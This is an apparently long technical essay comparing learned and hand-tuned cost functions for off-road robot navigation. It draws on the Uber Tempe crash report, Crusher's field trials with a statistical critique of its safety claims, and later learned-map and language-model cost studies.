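Cost functions and planners raise a similar but deeper problem when a person does the planning. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person as a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour, including any bias or mistake. An observer sees only the behaviour π = p(R).

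For any behaviour and any reward function, there is a planner that produces that behaviour when given that reward function. A planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the behaviour is enough to prove this. Watching a person therefore cannot rule out any reward function unless the observer assumes something about how the person plans.

An expert who drives around bushes may dislike them and plan well, may love them and always choose the worst available route, or may have no preferences and drive that way out of habit. All three explanations predict the same driving on every map, so more demonstrations cannot decide between them. This differs from uncertainty over whether the cost of bush is 4 or 40, which a demonstration with a well-placed hedge can settle.

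Preferring the simplest explanation does not necessarily rule out the second and third, even though they seem absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only a few extra instructions, so the explanation that the person loves bushes and plans perversely is about as simple as the explanation that they dislike bushes and plan well. The explanation from habit is among the simplest possible because it needs only a description of the behaviour. A realistic account also has to specify which choices were mistakes and how large they were. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer, but they present this as a conjecture. Both simplicity results also depend on choosing a reasonable programming language.

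Despite their argument, engineers can separate a robot's costs from its planning. They can read the planner's code and open the costmap file, so they don't have to infer either from the robot's driving. The argument would apply more strongly to a robot whose single network goes from images to steering, because it has no recorded costmap to separate the two.

However, the demonstrator's planner is unknown. Maximum margin planning and LEARCH assume that the demonstrator plans almost perfectly, and the maximum-entropy model assumes that the demonstrator's errors are random. These assumptions rule out the perverse expert, but they also make the methods wrongly learn any regular mistake as a preference.

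Suppose the driver's true cost for bush is 2 per cell, so the shortcut costs 10 and is better than the 12-cell detour. From the driver's seat, bush appears to fill five of the shortcut's eight cells instead of two, so the driver estimates a cost of 3 + 10 = 13 and takes the detour. The training program has the correct map and assumes the driver chose the lowest-cost route, so it concludes that bush costs more than 3. The robot's costs are now wrong, even though perception, the learning program and the robot's planner all worked as designed.

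An engineer could find this mistake by showing the driver the recorded map and asking whether the detour was still worth it. The driver's answer is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too, and the engineer has to assume that people answer questions about maps roughly according to their preferences. This assumption is mild, although Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's statements about their own values shift with details as small as the order of the questions. They also note that people routinely judge each other's wants and mistakes, often agree, and must therefore share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. When a robot team says a cost function is wrong, it is therefore always relying on someone's judgement of what the demonstrator wanted.

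### The crash in Tempe

The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows that many design choices can contribute to one failure. The final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes these choices in detail. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself at about 44 mph at night. Its sensors detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian, and each time it reclassified her, it lost its record of her movement.

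Besides the lost record of her movement, several choices made the wrong classifications dangerous:

- The software treated objects of unknown type as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's way.
- It gave pedestrians away from a crosswalk no goal, so it could predict that one would cross only from her movement, and only while it kept classifying her as a pedestrian.
- When it detected an emergency, it held back braking for one second while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to act.
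- If the braking it was allowed to use could not prevent a collision, it slowed the car gradually and sounded an alert, but did not brake fully to soften the impact.

Uber had also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking while its software was driving. The last safeguard was a single operator, who was looking down towards her phone. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

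A rough calculation shows that the one-second delay was harmful because the prediction came so late. The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and increase its braking by at most 5 m/s³, so it needed about 41 m to stop from 44 mph. The delay added 20 m. The car was roughly 110 m away when its sensors first detected the woman, so a correct prediction within the next two and a half seconds would have left room to stop, even with the delay. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the delay held back braking for a full second in the crash.

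Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because false alarms might otherwise cause violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. Like the bush cost of 6, the delay was a planning setting that compensated for errors in perception. Removing it without reducing the false alarms would have brought back the risk of those manoeuvres.

As with the 10-cell detour, more than one change would probably have been enough on its own to prevent the crash. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also listed several contributing factors. Uber had assessed risk inadequately, supervised its operators weakly and lacked measures against their growing inattention, all of which the NTSB traced to a poor safety culture. The other factors were the pedestrian's crossing away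 from a crosswalk while impaired and insufficient oversight by Arizona's transport department.

Uber changed several things after the crash. Its software now kept an object's earlier positions when the object's class changed, and it braked as hard as its limits allowed even when it could only soften a collision. Uber also left Volvo's safety systems on. An engineer filling in a form that allowed one primary cause per failure could have entered "safety driver" and left the software unchanged. The board states that it does not assign fault or blame. Its purpose is to prevent the next accident, so it can recommend a repair for every contributing factor without deciding how much each one contributed.

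### Repairing and reporting joint faults

A robot team can take the same approach, starting with its software releases. Learned costs may depend on unknown perception errors, so the team should retrain the costs after every perception change, including a recalibrated sensor or a bug fix. It should also test the old costs with the new perception software on held-out drives. If the match with those drives gets worse and recovers after retraining, the old costs had probably adapted to the old perception errors. Until the costs are retrained, keeping the old perception software is safer than running the new software with the old costs, unless the fault in the old software is itself dangerous.

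Engineers should test repairs in combination. Repairs to perception, costs and planning give only seven combinations, and on a logged costmap most of them require little more than adding up the costs of two paths again. The number roughly doubles with each additional repair, so ten repairs would give 1,023 combinations. A quicker method is to apply all the repairs at once, check that the failure disappears, and then undo them one at a time. At the 12-cell detour, undoing either repair brings the failure back, so both are necessary. At the 10-cell detour, undoing either one makes no difference, and engineers have to apply each repair alone to learn that either is sufficient.

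The failure record should then state which sets of repairs prevent the failure. For the two detours, the entries would read "perception and costs together" and "perception or costs". Suppose a team investigates 20 failures and finds that 8 need only a perception repair, 7 need only a cost repair, and 5 need both. Perception then contributed to 13 failures and the cost function to 12. If the team had to name one component for each failure, it could report anywhere from 8 to 13 perception failures, depending on the order in which it ran the checks.

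## Are learned costs more reliable than hand-tuned ones?

A learned cost function can absorb a perception fault or copy a driver's mistake, but an engineer who tunes costs until the robot drives well can build in the same errors. Learning makes a robot more reliable only if it leaves fewer such errors or makes them easier to find. The case that Silver and colleagues make for it rests on four premises:

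1. Demonstrations give engineers an explicit criterion, which is that the robot should choose the routes people chose.
2. Held-out drives measure how well the costs carry over to new ground.
3. When perception or planning changes, a program can retrain the costs, so nobody has to retune them.
4. People are better at showing good driving than at putting numbers on it.

### Objections to the case for learning

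Silver and colleagues describe a learned cost function as the simplest one that meets the constraints implied by the demonstrations. Engineers have no such definition for deciding when a hand-tuned function is right. But the criterion only measures agreement with a driver, which can be almost perfect on a route where the robot hits a rock. An engineer who watches the robot in the field at least judges the driving itself. Teams can run the same field tests on learned costs, and people outside the team can repeat the agreement measurement because its criterion is written down.

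A team can use held-out drives to measure how well hand-tuned costs generalise, just as well as it can for learned ones. Learning mainly helps by making it practical to repeat the test with a different site left out each time.

Retraining is risky because it can shift every cost on the map, while a hand edit usually changes one rule for a known reason. A robot retrained after failing at a thicket may start to treat gravel differently. Hand edits can also have side effects, as the bush cost of 40 did at the gap in the hedge. The team has to repeat its tests after either kind of change, but retraining mostly takes computing time, while retuning takes days of an engineer's work.

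Some preferences are much easier to state than to demonstrate by driving. The rule "never drive within 2 m of a cliff edge" takes one line, but no number of careful drives proves that the driver would never break it. In *Learning Autonomy*, Nagariya, Filev and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated Warthog robot on about five minutes of driving. It learned to prefer mud to rock, rock to water, and water to impassable ground, including in some combinations the driver had never faced. But they had written this order down beforehand to judge the result, so an engineer could have entered it by hand. People find it harder to say how far the robot should leave its path to avoid water, and the order doesn't determine that distance. The study did not compare the learned trade-off with a hand-set one.

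All four premises are about how easily a team can produce and check a cost function, so the team still has to drive the robot to find out whether it fails less often with that cost function.

### Crusher's tuning effort

Crusher's engineers redesigned and retuned the onboard cost function for more than three years. Their version-control logs contain 145 changes to its structure and more than 300 changes to its parameters, roughly one change every two or three days. They also tried many unrecorded changes. Silver and colleagues estimate that this work took hundreds of hours in total. People spent a few hours, spread over several months, collecting the final training set for the learned function, which contained about 3 km of driving.

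The difference was similar for overhead maps. Before a field test, classifying the satellite images and tuning the costs took one to two days, while drawing example routes took one to two hours. On a 2 km² site, the engineered map took an hour and the example routes took 12 minutes.

These figures somewhat overstate the advantage of learning. The learned function used a perception system that had matured during the same three years, and the hours don't include developing LEARCH or adapting it to Crusher's local planner. The team also applied LEARCH only to the detailed costmap, which extends to 20 m, because the longer-range system learned to match the short-range system's costs. But much of that development and adaptation only has to be done once, since another team could reuse the method, whereas an engineer tuning by hand has to start again on each new robot.

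### Two overhead maps on the same courses

Silver and colleagues tested learned and engineered overhead maps at two sites, several months apart. Crusher drove each course once with each map, with the rest of its software unchanged. It also drove the second course once with no overhead map. The onboard cost function, which was still hand-tuned, added up the cost of the ground the vehicle crossed.

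| Course | Overhead map | Distance | Average speed | Total cost | Highest cost at any point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Learned | 6.63 km | 2.59 m/s | 11,108 | 23.6 |
| 1 | Engineered | 6.49 km | 2.38 m/s | 14,385 | 264.5 |
| 2 | Learned | 6.01 km | 2.32 m/s | 17,942 | 100.2 |
| 2 | Engineered | 5.81 km | 2.23 m/s | 21,220 | 517.9 |
| 2 | None | 6.19 km | 1.65 m/s | 26,693 | 224.9 |

With the learned map, Crusher drove 2% to 3% further, but the hand-tuned onboard function scored the total cost of its driving 23% lower on the first course and 15% lower on the second. Crusher was also slightly faster. The onboard function had no built-in bias towards the learned map, so it is a reasonable basis for comparison, although its costs are an engineer's opinion of the terrain and don't measure damage.

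On the second course, the engineered map cut the total cost by about 5,500 compared with no map, and the learned map cut it by a further 3,300. However, the worst single spot with the engineered map had more than twice the highest cost that Crusher met with no map. One spot proves little, but a wrong map can lead a robot into high-cost terrain.

Silver and colleagues treated each leg between waypoints as an independent trial and found that the improvement in average cost was significant at the 5% level and the improvement in speed at the 10% level. But the legs of one run share the same weather, light and vehicle condition, and each map was run only once on each course, so the test cannot separate the effects of these conditions from the effect of the map.

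Learned maps became Crusher's default in 2007 and 2008. The vehicle drove more than 600 km on them in trials monitored by the project's sponsor, plus hundreds of kilometres in other field tests. This shows that the team could rely on learned maps across sites with very different terrain, but the paper gives no failure rates for learned or engineered maps over those distances, so we can't conclude that the learned ones were safer.

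### Four cost functions on board

The onboard costs had a more demanding test. Silver and colleagues compared the engineered function with three learned ones over about 150 km in total. Each function had 295 trials, and each trial was one leg between two waypoints, about 127 m long on average. The first learned function learned its costs with the global planner and the second with the local planner. The third also used the local planner, but added replanning, a step that first matched the expert's drive to manoeuvres the planner could produce.

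| Cost function | Safety stops per trial | Stops in 295 trials | Average commanded speed | Changes of direction per 100 m | Motor current |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered | 0.027 | about 8 | 3.24 m/s | 10.7 | 7.53 A |
| Learned, global planner | 0.054 | about 16 | 3.34 m/s | 8.1 | 7.11 A |
| Learned, local planner | 0.034 | about 10 | 3.28 m/s | 10.0 | 7.35 A |
| Learned, local planner with replanning | 0.030 | about 9 | 3.39 m/s | 8.2 | 7.02 A |

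The counts in the third column are correct only if the published figures are averages per trial, as the table's caption suggests. If they were averages per kilometre, each function would have had only one or two stops, far too few for any difference to be significant.

The vehicle drove faster, turned less and made twice as many safety stops with the function learned using the global planner as with the engineered one. The learned function's obstacle costs were too low for the local planner, which steered the vehicle. A team that tested only this version would have concluded that learned costs were more dangerous, although all three versions came from the same method and demonstrations.

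The version with replanning did best overall. Compared with the engineered function, it drove about 5% faster, changed direction less often, and put less load on the motors and suspension. Silver and colleagues found all these differences statistically significant. They attribute the improvement to less noise in the learned costs, which made the vehicle react less to harmless ground that had been given a high cost. However, vertical acceleration was slightly but significantly higher, so the ride was rougher by that measure.

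Few comparisons use such a strong baseline. The engineered cost function had been tuned for three years, and the learned functions were tested against it on the same vehicle with the same planner.

### Is the claim of equal safety justified?

Silver and colleagues describe the best learned function as "seemingly" as safe as the engineered one, because the difference in safety stops was not statistically significant. With about 8 stops in one set of trials and 9 in the other, the observed difference is one stop in 295 trials. If p₁ and p₂ are the two stop rates and n is the number of trials for each, an approximate 95% interval for the true difference is

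$$(p_2-p_1)\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n}+\frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

Here, this gives a difference of 0.3 ± 2.7 percentage points, so the learned function could cause anywhere from 2.4 fewer stops per 100 trials than the engineered one to 3.0 more. The engineered function caused 2.7 stops per 100 trials, so 3.0 more would more than double its rate. As a ratio, the data are consistent with the learned function causing anywhere from fewer than half as many stops as the engineered one to almost three times as many.

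A non-significant difference means only that the data don't rule out equality, and with so few stops, they don't rule out a serious difference either. If the learned function caused twice as many stops, a comparison of the totals in a trial of this size would reach significance only about 40% of the time. The paper reports that the global-planner version's doubled rate is significant, but it uses a leg-by-leg comparison, which can detect smaller differences than the totals can. In the totals alone, two equally safe functions would produce a split at least as uneven as 16 to 8 about 15% of the time by chance.

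To show equivalence, a team must first decide how large a difference matters. If it accepts, for example, at most one extra stop per 100 legs, it needs an interval whose upper end is below 1 percentage point. The upper end of Crusher's interval is 3.0. If both functions truly cause three stops per 100 legs, the team needs about 3,600 legs with each to have an 80% chance of showing equivalence at 95% one-sided confidence. That is 12 times as many as Crusher drove, or about 460 km per function at the same leg length. Comparing the functions leg by leg could reduce the number of legs needed if the same legs tend to cause trouble for both.

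The count also weights a gentle stop beside a log the same as one that saves the vehicle from a ravine. Crusher's trials are good evidence that a few hours of demonstration can produce costs roughly as safe as those from years of tuning, but they don't show which of the two was safer.

### Later comparisons

In 2026, Viswanath and colleagues compared several overhead maps using 356 human-driven routes, averaging 412 m, from 20 scenes kept out of training. For each map, a planner produced four candidate paths, and only the one closest to the driven route counted. The distance between two paths is roughly the largest gap between two people who walk them from start to finish, pacing themselves to keep that gap as small as possible.

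One of the maps came from an earlier system, which *Trailblazer* (Viswanath, Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) presented as a way to learn costs without manual tuning. The paper reported good results in field tests in North Carolina but included no runs on the same routes with a hand-tuned map. Another system, OVerSeeC, uses a vision-language model to assign costs to satellite images from a written description of the desired behaviour.

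| Map | How it sets costs | Average distance from the driven route |
|---|---|---|
| Height map | Elevation alone | 108.4 m |
| Trailblazer | Learned from driven routes | 91.6 m |
| OVerSeeC | Written instructions | 77.5 m |
| Hand-designed | Weights tuned separately for each site | 68.4 m |
| New learned map | Driven routes plus terrain rules | 61.3 m |

The new learned map came 10% closer to the drivers than the hand-designed one and was closer on 62.5% of the routes. It used the same weights everywhere, while the hand-designed map had new weights for each site. A robot at a new site would not have weights tuned for it, so the practical advantage of learning is probably larger than 10%. But the hand-designed map beat Trailblazer by 23 m, so learning from demonstrations does not guarantee a better map than careful tuning.

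The winning map also depended a good deal on engineers' work. Its training combined driven routes, which show where vehicles can go but provide little information about other ground, with hand-written rules, such as one that rates steeper ground as harder to cross. Viswanath and colleagues removed parts of this training in turn and tested the results on 73 pairs of routes, each with a heavily used route and a little-used alternative between the same two points. When they trained on driven routes alone, the ratings of the two routes differed by only 0.019 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adding the terrain rules raised the gap to 0.124, and adding mapped trails and past traffic as well raised it to 0.200.

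In field tests on four routes, their robot needed 2 interventions with the learned map and 14 without it. The runs without it used no long-range map at all, so the comparison shows the value of having a map, as Crusher's run without one did. It can't show whether a hand-designed map would have done as well.

Researchers have done less to compare learned and hand-tuned onboard costs directly. Triest, Shaban and colleagues (2026) note in *TravSUITE* that hand-designed costs based on slope and roughness are known to treat tall but soft vegetation as an obstacle. Their system learns costs from 50 m stretches of expert driving, using a procedure similar to LEARCH. The same neural network also fills in ground that the sensors can't see yet. It learns to do this without manual labels, from maps that include readings taken later in the drive.

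They report up to 80% fewer navigation errors and 5% higher speed in trials on a real vehicle. They credit these gains to filling in the map and allowing for uncertainty, so the figures don't measure the benefit of learning the costs. Joint training also makes it harder to tell whether a failure came from the terrain estimates or the costs. If one network produces both, retraining it to correct a cost can also change the terrain estimates.

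The 2023 ensemble trial compared learned costs only with a simple obstacle map, which is much easier to beat than a graded cost function that engineers have tuned for years. Since Crusher, the evidence that robots drive better with learned costs than with well-tuned ones comes mainly from how closely their planned routes match human routes on recorded maps.

### Other ways to set the costs

A team can also keep an ordinary planner and learn its settings. In *APPLD*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2020) recorded a person driving a small four-wheeled robot through a maze for 52 seconds. A program divided the drive into four stretches, such as a narrow corridor and an open space. For each stretch, it searched for the values of eight planner settings, including the safety margin around obstacles and the weight on staying near the path, that best reproduced the person's commands. While driving, the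 robot recognised which stretch its surroundings resembled and switched to the settings for that stretch.

Xiao and colleagues report that these settings outperformed the manufacturer's defaults and, in a second experiment on another robot, settings tuned by experts. The defaults are a weak baseline, since they limited the maze robot to 0.5 m/s when it could reach 2 m/s. The method also assumes that the demonstration comes from the place where the robot will work, so these results don't show how well it works on new terrain. An engineer can still read and check all eight numbers, which is harder with a neural network's weights.

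Robots can also learn costs from how rough their own ride is, with no expert to imitate. In *How Does It Feel?*, Guaman Castro, Triest and colleagues (2022) measured how strongly an all-terrain vehicle shook up and down, and trained a network to predict the shaking from images, terrain height and speed. On three courses totalling 4.5 km, the vehicle needed 16 interventions with the learned costs and 27 with a map that marked only tall objects as obstacles. The learned costs did better on every course, but if the two methods were equally good, a difference at least this large in the total would still occur by chance about 13% of the time.

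Shaking is an imperfect measure of what people want. Three people rated 220 short drives for difficulty, and shaking correlated with their average score at 0.66, so it accounted for less than half of the variation. A robot that learns only from contact also has to drive into an obstacle to discover that it is one, as Silver and colleagues observe. Guaman Castro and colleagues avoided this by adding a fixed height limit to the learned map.

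Language models can let people adjust costs without choosing numbers or giving demonstrations. Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026), in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, let a passenger in a simulated car say "I'm feeling dizzy" or "I am running late". OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then chose six weights, on a scale from 1 to 10, for aims such as speed, gentle steering and low collision risk. The passenger read a plain description of the change and had to approve it before the car used the weights.

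In a simulated merge from a ramp, one set of weights led to a collision. The language model had chosen them for a description in which the car had already joined the lane and faced no immediate risk, but the car used them before it had merged. Switching descriptions at the right moment avoided the crash. Weights that suited the described situation failed because the description was false, much as a correct terrain cost fails when perception labels a bush as grass.

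The passenger's approval is a limited safeguard because the description leaves out the numbers. The program divides each weight by the average of all six, so raising one weakens the others. If all six are at 5 and the model raises speed to 9, the weight on collision risk falls by 12%, though its setting is still 5. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues acknowledge that a language model's explanation may not reflect what it did, and let passengers correct the behaviour during the drive. The settings multiply nominal weights that are tuned by hand.

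OVerSeeC had a similar problem on satellite maps, because its instructions were only a few sentences long and did not capture what the drivers knew. The planner found shortcuts through terrain that the drivers had avoided, so its paths cost on average only about a quarter as much per cell as the drivers' routes.

### What a safety argument adds

A safety argument is a series of steps, each supported by evidence, to show that a robot is safe enough for a stated use. Agreement with held-out drives can be one step. The other steps have to cover situations where the learned costs may be wrong, whichever method produced them.

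The stated use of a learned cost function should match what its training data covered. When Guaman Castro and colleagues drove along the same kind of trail at different speeds, the measured shaking rose by about a quarter between 7 and 10 m/s, but the predicted cost fell slightly. They attributed this to a lack of fast driving in the training data. A team with that result could limit the robot to 7 m/s until it has collected more data at higher speeds. Viswanath and colleagues similarly left routes near quarry edges out of one test. Onboard sensors have difficulty detecting these edges, so the team judged it too dangerous to run the robot there without the long-range map.

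Rules outside the learned costs can set limits that no demonstration can override. In the earlier example, where the learned cost of a boulder field was too low, a limit on step height would remove the route before the planner compared costs. At worst, the error could then lead to a poor choice among passable routes. *Multistep Belief Space Dynamics Learning For Risk-Aware Control* (2026) describes an off-road controller that separates ordinary risk from "lethal" ground. Each of its costs is zero below a lower threshold, rises up to an upper threshold, and then jumps to a penalty high enough to work as a limit. One cost uses the forces on the left and right wheels to estimate how close the vehicle is to rolling over.

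Someone still has to choose the thresholds by hand. Guaman Castro and colleagues set the height limit at 1.5 m in their short tests and 0.5 m on the long courses. A low limit rules out tall grass that the vehicle could cross, while a high one lets it approach a rock that could stop it. A height limit also does not keep the vehicle out of holes. Adding such a rule after training changes the planner that the costs were learned with, so the team should include the rule in training or repeat its tests.

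A large penalty is weaker than a prohibition. The simulated car that crashed while merging had a large penalty for any trajectory with more than a 5% predicted chance of collision, and the language model could not change it. Such a penalty can work only if the prediction is right and the planner has found at least one safe alternative. A robot therefore also needs a safe response, such as stopping and calling an operator, for when every candidate trajectory breaks a limit.

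Monitoring can show when the robot has left the conditions the tests covered. Disagreement between several learned cost functions is one warning sign. Triest and colleagues list another, reconstruction error. A network learns to compress familiar terrain data and rebuild it, so a poor reconstruction suggests the terrain is new. Neither sign would reveal the rock hidden in tall grass. A sensitive monitor also makes the robot less useful. If it stops the robot wrongly once per kilometre, an operator has to restart it 20 times on a 20 km course.

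The team can also monitor failures over time. If it expects 8 safety stops in 295 legs, as with Crusher's engineered function, it could decide to investigate at 14. The count would reach 14 about 3% of the time if the underlying rate had not changed, and about 73% of the time if it had doubled. Waiting for 295 legs is slow, so the team should still examine each serious stop as it happens.

Teams have to reassess reliability after every update to the costs, perception or planner. Most can't repeat 3,600 field legs after each retraining, so they have to decide which earlier evidence still applies. Engineers can replay the held-out drives to find where the old and new versions choose different routes, then test the vehicle in the places that matter most. If a new version changes no route on a large and varied set of drives, the old field results remain relevant, though they are weaker evidence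 for terrain that the set doesn't contain.

Learned costs are harder to validate when the robot keeps updating them as it drives. *Value Function-Guided MPPI for Hierarchical Planning and Control in Off-Road Autonomous Navigation* describes METAVerse, a system that adjusts its predicted terrain costs based on how much the robot has just been shaken. This helps on unfamiliar ground, but by the end of a drive the robot may be using costs that nobody has tested. A team can keep adapted costs within a range it has already tested, record every change, and restore the approved version before the next drive.
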